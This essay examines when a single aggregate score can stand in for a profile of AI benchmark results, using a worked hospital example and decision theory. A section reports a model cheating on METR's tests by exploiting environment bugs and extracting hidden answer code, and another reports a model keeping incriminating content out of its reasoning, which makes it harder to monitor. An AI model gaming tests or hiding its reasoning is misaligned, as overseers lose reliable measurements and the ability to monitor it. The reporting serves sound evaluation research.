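# When a single score can replace a profile of measures in AI evaluation

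## Profiles, aggregate scores and the choice they serve

Evaluators of AI systems usually run many tests on each system, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and requests it ought to refuse. They often also record what the system costs to run. Many evaluators then combine some of the results into a single number, called an aggregate score or index, and rank systems by it. Decision theorists and health economists have long studied when such a number is enough to choose by, and when the person choosing still needs the separate results. Anyone who has to pick an AI system from a published ranking now faces the same problem.

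On 7 September 2026, the language models Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, shared first place in one such ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, gave each of them 53 points. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from a few days earlier, lists their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With tools allowed, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. A buyer who sees only the overall score of 53 would miss this difference.

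Fable 5.1 and Astra tied partly because their leads on different tests roughly cancelled. Humanity's Last Exam made up 10% of the index at that date. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so OpenAI's percentages did not go into the 53. If the same gap of 7.8 points had appeared in Artificial Analysis's results, it would have put Fable 5.1 ahead by 0.78 of an index point, which can easily disappear when scores are rounded to whole numbers. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 jobs that a model carries out through a computer's command line, also counted for 10%. Astra led there by 59.1% to 52.0%, worth 0.71 of a point in the other direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) also had Astra ahead by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, while Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, a simulation of office projects that last several weeks.

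Price had no weight in the index at all. Artificial Analysis printed it separately: an average of $7.63 per task for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra. A buyer who cared equally about everything in the index would have had a good reason to take Astra, and one whose staff mostly do long office projects might have paid the difference. (The tie did not last. On the next major version of the index, by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Astra stood eight points ahead of Fable 5.1.)

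A long list of results is not always a better guide than a single score, because a seller can slant the list by choosing what to include, just as an index-maker can slant a score by choosing the weights. OpenAI's launch table has about forty rows, of which seventeen have figures for both Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra leads in all but two of those, Humanity's Last Exam and an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2. Someone counting rows would conclude that Astra was better at nearly everything, but OpenAI chose the rows, and some of them are its own internal tests.

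### Measures, profiles and weights

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which testers give a system many instances of a task, score each one (for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and condense the scores into a summary figure such as percentage accuracy. A measure is one such figure, or any other quantity that matters to the choice, such as cost. A system's evaluation profile is the list of its results on each measure. An aggregate score is one number that a fixed formula computes from the profile.

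The most common formula for a single score is a weighted average. Raschka, a researcher who keeps a gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, and a total of 26.0. That version of the Artificial Analysis index weights the four categories equally, so the total is their average, give or take rounding. None of the four scores is within five points of it. If they relied on the total alone, a firm that wants help with office documents would underestimate the model, and a laboratory that wants help with physics would overestimate it.

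A profile is also a summary, though, because each entry is an average over many instances. Burnell describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown by group showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. A profile with only one entry for accuracy would have hidden this difference, as an index would. Whoever makes the choice therefore has to decide which measures belong in the profile before asking whether a single score can replace it.

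Some things that matter may have no measure yet. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it scored near the top of the index. But in the newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports mostly negative feedback from users and attributes it to the model's poor grasp of what they wanted. This is one commentator's reading of the reactions, not a test result. If he is right, a buyer would not have found the fault by checking the component scores, unless one of the components happened to test for it.

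"Weight" here means a trade-off rate: how much of one measure the decision-maker would give up for one unit of another. In ordinary speech it means something like importance. In a weighted average S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a result and each w its weight, one extra point on measure i makes up for a loss of wᵢ/wⱼ points on measure j. In the September index, accuracy on a test of factual recall had a weight of 10%, and avoiding invented answers on the same test had 5%. One more point of accuracy therefore made up for two points lost on avoiding invented answers. Few buyers who looked up a model's rank will have known they were accepting that trade-off.

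Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, which use largely the same tests but weight them differently. Its Healthcare & Medical Index gives 25% to medical knowledge and 10% to not making things up, such as drug interactions or doses, so a one-point gain in knowledge offsets a 2.5-point drop in the other score. The company bases these weights on how often each capability comes up in the field's work. That is reasonable for a general-purpose index, but how often a skill is needed doesn't show how much harm its failure does, and a hospital may care more about the harm.

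### Who relies on one number, and why

Artificial Analysis offers its index as a tool for comparing models and calls it the most useful synthesis in existence, but warns that it "may not apply directly to every use case". Buyers are the obvious audience, but developers use it too. OpenAI put it in the launch table, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Forecasters tend to follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses it to judge whether progress is speeding up, and Anthropic (2026) mentions its own internal version.

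Governments also use this method. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. The underlying score was 800, with a 95% margin of 28 points either way, against 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, a gap of that size means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The same table gives results for nine benchmarks, and the gap varies widely among them. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model was within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The eight-month gap would therefore matter much less to a school that wanted a mathematics tutor than to a software company.

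There is still a good case for a single number, most obviously because it is faster to use. A table with forty rows and six models has 240 cells, many of them blank, so people shortlisting suppliers will use a sortable column instead if it is good enough.

Comparing models over time is harder without an aggregate score. Individual tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index in September for that reason, and a buyer who had tracked progress by that test alone would have had to start again. Epoch AI gives the same reason for combining benchmarks, since the combined scale can remain useful after any one of them stops being so. An estimate like "eight months behind" requires a common scale of this kind.

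An average also varies less by chance than most of the results that go into it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives margins of error for nine benchmarks, which range from 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If these are standard errors (the typical size of a chance deviation) and the errors are independent, a plain average of the nine results would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is as small as the error of the most precise test and less than a fifth of the error of the noisiest. CAISI fits a statistical model instead of taking a plain average, but the principle is the same. Averaging reduces only chance error, so it cannot correct for tests that don't suit the buyer's purpose.

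Perhaps for that reason, CAISI reports some results separately from its capability score. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025, but similar in cyber capabilities to one from February 2026. It reported resistance to hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests under separate headings, and did not weigh them against skill at mathematics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models, likewise publishes a breakdown by domain with each company's grade.

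### Four systems for a hospital

The following example is invented because real products change too quickly and have too many measures for a worked example. A hospital wants an AI system to draft discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what to watch for. It compares four candidates on three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of summaries without a factual error, danger-flagging is the percentage of high-risk cases that the system marks as high-risk, and cost is in dollars per 1,000 summaries.

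| System | Accuracy (%) | Danger-flagging (%) | Cost per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | $40 |
| B | 88 | 97 | $30 |
| C | 95 | 80 | $20 |
| D | 70 | 95 | $35 |

Each row is a profile. A crude aggregate score is the average of accuracy and danger-flagging, leaving out cost. This average is 91 for A, 92.5 for B, 87.5 for C and 82.5 for D.

Whether a score can replace the table depends on what "replace" means, and people who argue about indices often mean different things by it. It can mean that the score has ordinal equivalence, which requires it to rank the options exactly as the decision-maker's value function does. A value function is a formula that gives higher numbers to profiles the decision-maker prefers. "Replace" can also mean that the score is sufficient for a decision, so that knowing the profile as well would not improve the expected result of the choice. The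 expected result is the average over all possible results, weighted by their probability.

A score can have either property without the other. Suppose the hospital, after careful thought, prefers B to A, A to C and C to D. The average puts them in the same order, so it has ordinal equivalence and is enough if the hospital only has to choose one system. But the hospital must also decide what its doctors should check before a summary goes out. System B leaves a factual error in 12% of summaries and misses 3% of high-risk cases, so the doctors should spend most of their time checking facts. With the two figures swapped, 97% for accuracy and 88% for danger-flagging, a system would also score 92.5, but the doctors should then look mainly for missed dangers. The hospital therefore can't use the average to decide what the doctors should check.

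A hospital that is short of money still likes B best, but it prefers C to A because C costs half as much. The average ranks A above C, so ordinal equivalence fails. This is harmless when the hospital is picking one system from all four, since it would choose B using either the average or the table. But if the maker of B withdraws its offer, a hospital that goes by the average will buy A, even though it would prefer C.

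## Ruling out options by dominance and hard limits

The hospital can drop one of its four systems before it sets any weights. B beats D on accuracy (88% against 70%), danger-flagging (97% against 95%) and cost ($30 against $35), so a buyer who cares about these three measures has no reason to choose D, however they weight them. B dominates D, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

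The other three, A, B and C, stay in because no other option dominates them. Economists call such options the Pareto frontier, after Vilfredo Pareto. A is more accurate than B but flags fewer dangers and costs more. C is the cheapest and the most accurate but the worst at flagging dangers. Dominance can't settle the choice among them, so the hospital needs weights.

Any index that rises whenever a measure improves will also put B above D. Changing D's figures to B's one at a time raises the index at every step, so B must score higher. The same argument covers formulas much more complicated than a weighted average. So if one option dominates all the others, every index of this kind ranks it first, and nobody needs to argue about weights. The guarantee is weaker when the index leaves a measure out. The hospital's crude average ignores cost, so it would give the same score to two systems that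 differed only in price.

A dominated option can still be better than some of the others for certain buyers. D flags more dangers than either A or C, so neither of them dominates it. If B's maker withdraws it, D returns to the frontier, and a hospital that cares about almost nothing except flagging dangers should then buy D. A buyer who rules out dominated options therefore has to reconsider them whenever the option that dominated them becomes unavailable.

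Two options aren't equally good just because they can't be compared without weights. The hospital can't compare A with B, or A with D, until it has weights. If it called both pairs ties, it would also have to call B and D a tie, but B is plainly better than D.

### Better, worse, unchanged or mixed

Health economists have tried this method on thousands of patients. In *Using the EQ-5D as a performance measurement tool in the NHS*, Devlin, Parkin and Browne (2009) used the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which patients report no problems (1), some problems (2) or extreme problems (3) with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Someone with the profile 21232 has some trouble walking, none with self-care, some with usual activities, extreme pain or discomfort, and some anxiety or depression. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles.

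Patients filled in the questionnaire before and after an operation. The researchers counted a patient as better if at least one answer had improved and none had got worse, and as worse in the opposite case. If some answers had improved and others had got worse, they called the change mixed. They named this the Paretian Classification of Health Change, and published it in a journal the next year as *Patient‐reported outcome measures in the NHS*. The percentages for five operations, rounded, were:

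| Operation | Patients | Better | Worse | Unchanged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 434 | 82 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Knee replacement | 449 | 73 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Hernia repair | 430 | 47 | 17 | 30 | 7 |
| Varicose veins | 266 | 56 | 13 | 27 | 5 |
| Cataract removal | 711 | 21 | 26 | 47 | 5 |

Only the mixed cases, in which a patient improved on some measures and got worse on others, need weights. They make up between 6% and 10% of the patients whose profile changed, so we can tell whether a hip replacement usually helps without deciding how to weigh pain against mobility.

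Comparisons between AI systems will seldom be this clear-cut. An operation that relieves pain will often make walking easier too, whereas two companies may have built their products with different priorities. The EQ-5D also has only three levels, so it misses many small losses, while a benchmark reported to a tenth of a percentage point shows nearly all of them. Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of measures grows. If each measure were an independent coin toss, one of two systems would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three measures, and once in 512 times with ten. Real test results tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than that, but a single reversal still prevents it. For example, GPT-6 Astra did not dominate Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch table because it lost on two measures.

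One profile can dominate another only on the measures that somebody chose to include, and the cataract results show why that choice matters. More patients got worse than got better on the questionnaire, but none of its five questions is about eyesight. Devlin and colleagues suggest that it may not be sensitive enough to pick up the effects of visual problems. They also found that a third of the cataract patients had reported no problems either before or after surgery, so the questionnaire could not record any improvement for them.

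An AI model can also lose its dominance when a measure is added. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is a "Pareto improvement" on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in handling unsafe requests safely and in not refusing harmless ones. This is meaningful because a developer can easily improve one result while worsening the other by making a model refuse more or less. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, since it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. With monitorability as a third measure, Astra no longer dominates Sol, and a buyer who cares about all three measures has to weight them to choose between the models.

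### Hard limits

A hard limit is a minimum on one measure that no gain on another can make up for. Suppose the hospital refuses to buy any system that flags fewer than 85% of high-risk cases. A, B and D pass, but C flags only 80%, so the hospital would rule it out even if it made no factual errors and cost nothing.

The hospital can apply the limit before or after removing dominated options and get the same list. If a system fails the limit, every system it dominates fails too, because none of them is better at flagging danger. After both steps, only A and B remain.

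The hospital could then rank the systems that pass by the average of accuracy and danger-flagging, which puts B first. This procedure is coherent because it never leads the hospital to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Every system that passes ranks above every system that fails, and the average settles the order within each group. Above 85%, the hospital still trades danger-flagging against accuracy. If it gave danger-flagging strict priority instead, the smallest gain in flagging would outweigh any loss of accuracy.

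But no weighted average gives the same ranking. If one system has 100% accuracy and 84% danger-flagging, and another has 70% and 85%, the hospital prefers the second because the first fails the limit. A weighted average would agree only if one point of danger-flagging counted for more than 30 points of accuracy. If both systems gain six points of danger-flagging, to reach 90% and 91%, both pass the limit, and the plain average puts the first ahead by 95 to 80.5. A weighted average would agree with that only if one point of danger-flagging counted for less than 30 points of accuracy, so no pair of weights can match the hospital's choice in both cases.

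A single number can express the rule if its formula contains a jump. The plain average always lies between 0 and 100, so if the hospital adds 101 points to the score of every system that passes, no failing system can outscore a passing one. Ordinary weighted indices, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, have no such jump, so a buyer with a hard limit also has to check the result on the measure it applies to.

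From the next section on, the hospital has no such limit, so C stays in play.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers use hard limits to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for separate dangers, including cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach it. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

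Neither condition is a test score. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also ran expert-led trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI based its judgement on all of this evidence.

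Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons alone. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model crosses the first threshold but not the second. It reports separately that the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's own researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour is low.

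Averaging these findings would make little sense, because being bad at hacking would not make a model any safer if it could help somebody design a new pathogen.

Unlike the hospital, which rejects a system that falls below its minimum, the developers add precautions when a model exceeds their limit. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical because it had judged the safeguards to be good enough, though it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A model must therefore be either below the limit or adequately safeguarded, whatever its results in mathematics or office work. The weakness is that the company decides both whether a model exceeds the limit and whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside testing only partly addresses this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined whether Opus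 5.5 was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### The case against hard limits

It is hard to justify setting the hospital's threshold at 85% rather than 84% or 87%. The problem is worse when the threshold is stated in words. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The older version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the newer one, a model has to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a model that falls short of the new threshold would also have fallen short of the old one.

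Weights are open to the same complaint, since nobody can prove that a test should count for 10% of an index and not 12%. A hospital can at least base its limit on current performance. If its own doctors catch 85% of high-risk cases today, a limit of 85% means "no worse than now". The hospital should also set the limit before it sees the results, because afterwards somebody who prefers C might claim that the limit was always meant to be 80%.

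Chance errors matter most near the limit. If the hospital tests each system on 100 high-risk cases, a system that would flag 84% in the long run has nearly an even chance of reaching 85% in the test. A system that would flag 85% in the long run will score 80% or below about one time in ten, so C's result may be due to chance. A larger test would prevent most of these errors. With 1,000 cases, a system with a long-run rate of 85% would almost never score as low as 80%.

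Where a larger test isn't possible, the decision-maker can choose which mistake to risk. In August, three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, though the doubt remains. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that take a great deal of human work.

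The hardest objection to answer is that a hard limit can rule out a huge gain because of a tiny shortfall. Suppose one system flags 84.9% of dangers and never makes a factual error, while a second flags 85% and has A's accuracy of 92%. If 5% of patients are high-risk, then in every 20,000 summaries the first system will miss one more danger than the second but avoid 1,600 summaries with a factual error. Under the limit, the hospital must buy the second.

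A hospital that would rather have the first system has a steep trade-off rate, not a hard limit at 85%, and should use a score that takes away more and more points as danger-flagging falls. A hard limit fits cases where something changes at the line, for example because the law sets a minimum or because the buyer has no authority to trade patients' safety for money. The hospital can also copy the developers and let a failed limit trigger a precaution. It could buy C on condition that a doctor reviews every case for danger signs, and apply the 85% limit to C and the doctor together.

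Anthropic seems to have moved somewhat in this direction. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on its model tests, describes version 3.0 of the company's policy as putting less emphasis on pass-or-fail capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can use more evidence than a single threshold, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken its own rule.

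### How a ruling on cheating gets into a capability score

Testers have to decide what counts as a success before they can compare scores, and METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on that decision. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

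Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes the four cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the estimate depends on how the tester treats cheating.

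METR's estimate for Sol depended heavily on how cheating was counted. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. With the cheating attempts discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few rulings on cheating can shift the result.

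The ruling also changes the ranking. METR had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sol's central estimate is below that figure under the standard rule and far above it under the most lenient one. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

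The right ruling depends on what the score is for. A firm that wants working software should count a cheat as a failure, because it doesn't get the software. Someone who wants to know what a model could do to a computer system has reason to take the cheating as a sign of ability.

Even the standard rule doesn't show how much a model cheats. If Sol cheated on a task it could not have solved anyway, the cheating did not lower its time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the 11.3 hours as roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, and a buyer who sees only the time horizon would consider the two models nearly equal. A buyer who won't accept cheating needs the cheating rate as a separate measure, and can set a hard limit on it. The limit would have to specify the test conditions, because METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the task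 instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

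## Testing whether one score can express the preferences

With D gone and no hard limit, the hospital has to choose among A, B and C. It is too early to argue about weights, because some reasonable preferences don't fit any weighted average, and a few don't fit any single score. The hospital can test its own preferences by asking itself questions about hypothetical systems.

### What the score has to match

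The index gives each profile x a score I(x). It has ordinal equivalence if, for any two profiles x and y, I(x) ≥ I(y) exactly when the hospital ranks x at least as high as y. A preferred profile then gets the higher score, and two profiles get the same score only if the hospital is indifferent between them.

If v is a value function for the hospital, the index I passes this test when I(x) = f(v(x)) for some strictly increasing function f, which means a larger input to f always gives a larger output. Doubling every score or adding 50 to each doesn't change the ranking, but rounding to whole numbers can, because it can create ties.

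The test gets easier to pass as the set of profiles shrinks. If accuracy and danger-flagging are measured in whole percentages, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible profiles and about 52 million pairs to put in the right order. The four systems on offer form only six pairs. A hospital that will buy one system and ignore the rest needs the score only to put its preferred system first. For the hospital that was short of money, the plain average put the right system first but did not order all four correctly.

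Matching the preferred order of a short list of systems proves little. Anyone can give four systems the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order the hospital prefers, but those numbers don't help to score a fifth. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make a similar point about AI systems that learn from numerical rewards. For any behaviour that follows a fixed rule based on the current situation, some reward ranks that behaviour first. Skalse and Abate ask instead for a reward that orders all behaviours correctly, because training seldom finds the best one and the designer has to accept what it finds. A buyer also needs the order below the top to be right, in case the best system is withdrawn. The maker of a public index needs the right order over all profiles, because they don't know what companies will release next.

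### When any score exists

A single score can express the hospital's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two profiles, the hospital either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

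If the number of profiles is finite, the two conditions are also enough to guarantee that a score exists. Each profile's score can be the number of other profiles the hospital considers worse. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) treats the existence of such a score as something like the fundamental theorem of his subject, with separate chapters on sets of options that can be listed one by one and sets too large to list.

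Cost and response time can in principle take any value, so their profiles belong to the larger kind. For these, the economist Gerard Debreu added a third condition in 1954, continuity. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states that if profiles x and y each approach a limit, and x is at least as good as y at every step, then x's limit must be at least as good as y's. An arbitrarily small change therefore can't reverse a strict preference. Preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous always have a continuous value function.

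Sensible buyers violate transitivity whenever they ignore small differences. Suppose the hospital treats averages less than two points apart as equal. Then 88 ties with 89.5, and 89.5 ties with 91, but 91 is better than 88. No index can give equal scores to both tied pairs and still score 91 above 88. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to keep the score but treat x as better than y only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. One number per system is then still enough, provided everyone knows the threshold.

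### Strict priority

Suppose an evaluator ranks systems by danger-flagging and uses accuracy only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous. A system with 90% danger-flagging and 95% accuracy beats one with 90% and 60%, but loses if the other system's danger-flagging rises by any amount.

If both measures can take any value from 0 to 100, no score can express these preferences, whether or not it is continuous. Consider two systems with the same level of danger-flagging, one with 0% accuracy and one with 100%. The second must score higher, so there is a gap between their scores. Every level of danger-flagging has such a gap, and the gaps can't overlap, because every system at a higher level must outscore every system at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every level would have a fraction of its own.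 But there are too few fractions for that, because a single endless list can include every fraction but not every value between 0 and 100.

Published test results avoid the problem because they come in steps. With whole percentages, the score 101 × danger-flagging + accuracy always puts danger-flagging first, since one more point of danger-flagging adds 101 and a drop in accuracy subtracts at most 100. It gives B 9,885, A 9,182 and C 8,175. With results to a tenth of a point, the multiplier has to be over 1,000. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) says that a single number can't represent strict priority, which is true of continuous measures but not of a table of rounded percentages.

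Strict priority may not be desirable, however. If the hospital tests danger-flagging on 100 high-risk cases, a result of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Two systems that flag danger equally well will then usually differ by a point or more by chance, so accuracy will rarely affect the choice.

A weaker priority is more useful. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training AI agents to search for information, with a reward equal to the quality of the final answer plus a quarter of the agent's progress in finding the right material. Both run from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, however well the search went, but a better search can outweigh a lead of 0.2 in answer quality. The researchers tried several multipliers on saved attempts and checked how often each reversed the ranking by answer quality, then settled on a quarter. The hospital could similarly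 use 20 × danger-flagging + accuracy. A lead of more than five points in danger-flagging would then always decide the ranking, but accuracy could outweigh a smaller one.

### When the measures can be added up

Most published indices are additive scores, which have the form v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), where each term depends on only one measure. A weighted average is the special case in which every term is linear. The terms can also be curved, so that an increase from 80% to 85% on danger-flagging adds more to the score than an increase from 92% to 97%.

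The condition for an additive score is mutual preferential independence. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, define preferential independence. A group of measures is preferentially independent of the rest if the buyer's preferences among profiles that differ only within the group stay the same whatever the levels of the other measures. Independence is mutual if this holds for every group. In practice, whenever two systems have the same result on some measure, the buyer should be able to choose between them without knowing what that result is.

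Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) proves that this is enough when at least three measures matter and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) gives a more general version in which the buyer covers one column at a time. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that even fewer checks are needed, and Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) turned such checks into interview questions. With three measures, two questions are enough. The hospital asks whether its choice between accuracy and danger-flagging depends on cost, and whether its choice between accuracy and cost depends on danger-flagging. If both answers are no, its preferences between danger-flagging and cost can't depend on accuracy either.

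The second question is the one the hospital may fail. Suppose that when a system flags only 80% of dangers, a doctor checks every summary. The doctor corrects most factual errors as well, so the hospital prefers 90% accuracy at $20 to 95% accuracy at $40. When a system flags 97% of dangers, nobody checks, and the factual errors go out uncorrected. The hospital then prefers 95% accuracy at $40. Write a, d and c for the terms of an additive score for accuracy, danger-flagging and cost. The two preferences require:

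a(90) + d(80) + c(20) > a(95) + d(80) + c(40)

a(95) + d(97) + c(40) > a(90) + d(97) + c(20)

The danger-flagging term is the same on both sides of each inequality, so it cancels. One inequality then requires a(90) + c(20) to be greater than a(95) + c(40), and the other requires it to be smaller. No choice of weights can make both true, even if the terms are nonlinear.

A score that isn't additive can still express these preferences. One example is danger-flagging + w × accuracy − cost, where w is 2 if danger-flagging is below 90% and 6 otherwise. At 80% danger-flagging, the cheaper system wins by 240 to 230, while at 97% the more accurate one wins by 627 to 617.

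It is often easier to change the measures. The hospital cares about the errors that remain after any checking. If the doctor catches four out of five errors, checking raises 90% accuracy to 98% and 95% to 99%, so the more accurate system's lead shrinks from five points to one. At $6 per point, a five-point lead is worth $30 and a one-point lead is worth $6, so only the larger lead justifies an extra $20. A plain sum therefore fits both preferences if it uses accuracy after checking. To compare a system that needs checking with one that doesn't, the hospital would also have to add the doctor's time to the cost. A buyer whose preferences fail the independence test should therefore first ask whether the measures describe the system alone or what happens when people use it.

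Formulas with interactions between measures quickly become unmanageable. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, discuss a general form with a coefficient for every measure and every product of measures, so it needs 7 coefficients for three measures and 1,023 for ten. They report that analysts usually give up on this form beyond three measures. They also have the impression that analysts in real applications often assume independence even when the evidence is against it.

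With only two measures, the column test is too weak, because covering one column leaves a single measure and the test then checks little more than whether higher accuracy is always better. Wakker gives the extra condition, named after the mathematician Thomsen. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between 94% accuracy with 93% danger-flagging and 92% with 96%, and also between 92% with 90% and 90% with 93%. If an additive score fits, each indifference gives an equation, and adding the two and cancelling the shared terms shows that 94% with 90% must be exactly as good as 90% with 96%. If the hospital clearly prefers one of these, an additive score can't express its preferences. When three or more measures matter, this condition follows from the column test.

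These theorems assume that the measures vary continuously. Wakker notes that for a finite set of profiles, the exact conditions form an infinite sequence, with no straightforward way to test them. A buyer with twenty stated preferences can still use a computer to check directly whether any set of terms satisfies all twenty.

### When the right order is not enough

A score can rank every profile correctly and still give misleading averages. Suppose three outcomes score 1, 4 and 9. An even gamble between the worst and the best averages 5, so it beats getting the middle outcome for certain. Taking square roots changes the scores to 1, 2 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but the gamble now averages 2 and ties with the middle outcome. The hospital's ranking of the three outcomes isn't enough to tell which answer is right.

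Averaging scores can cause the same problem as gambling. A hospital group might average an index over two departments, where one system scores 1 and 9 and another scores 4 and 4. The uneven system has the higher average on the first version of the index, but the two systems tie after taking the square root of each score. Roberts and colleagues call a comparison meaningless if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and they give comparing averages of a purely ordinal score as an example. Comparing medians avoids this problem because any increasing transformation leaves the middle score in the middle.

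An average needs a cardinal score, one in which the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which preferences have such a score, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates them. Preferences among gambles must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y. They must also satisfy independence, so if the hospital prefers B to A, it must prefer a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. If these conditions hold, there is a score whose average ranks every gamble correctly, and the only changes allowed are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Taking square roots is no longer allowed, because it changes the gaps of 3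 and 5 into gaps of 1 and 1.

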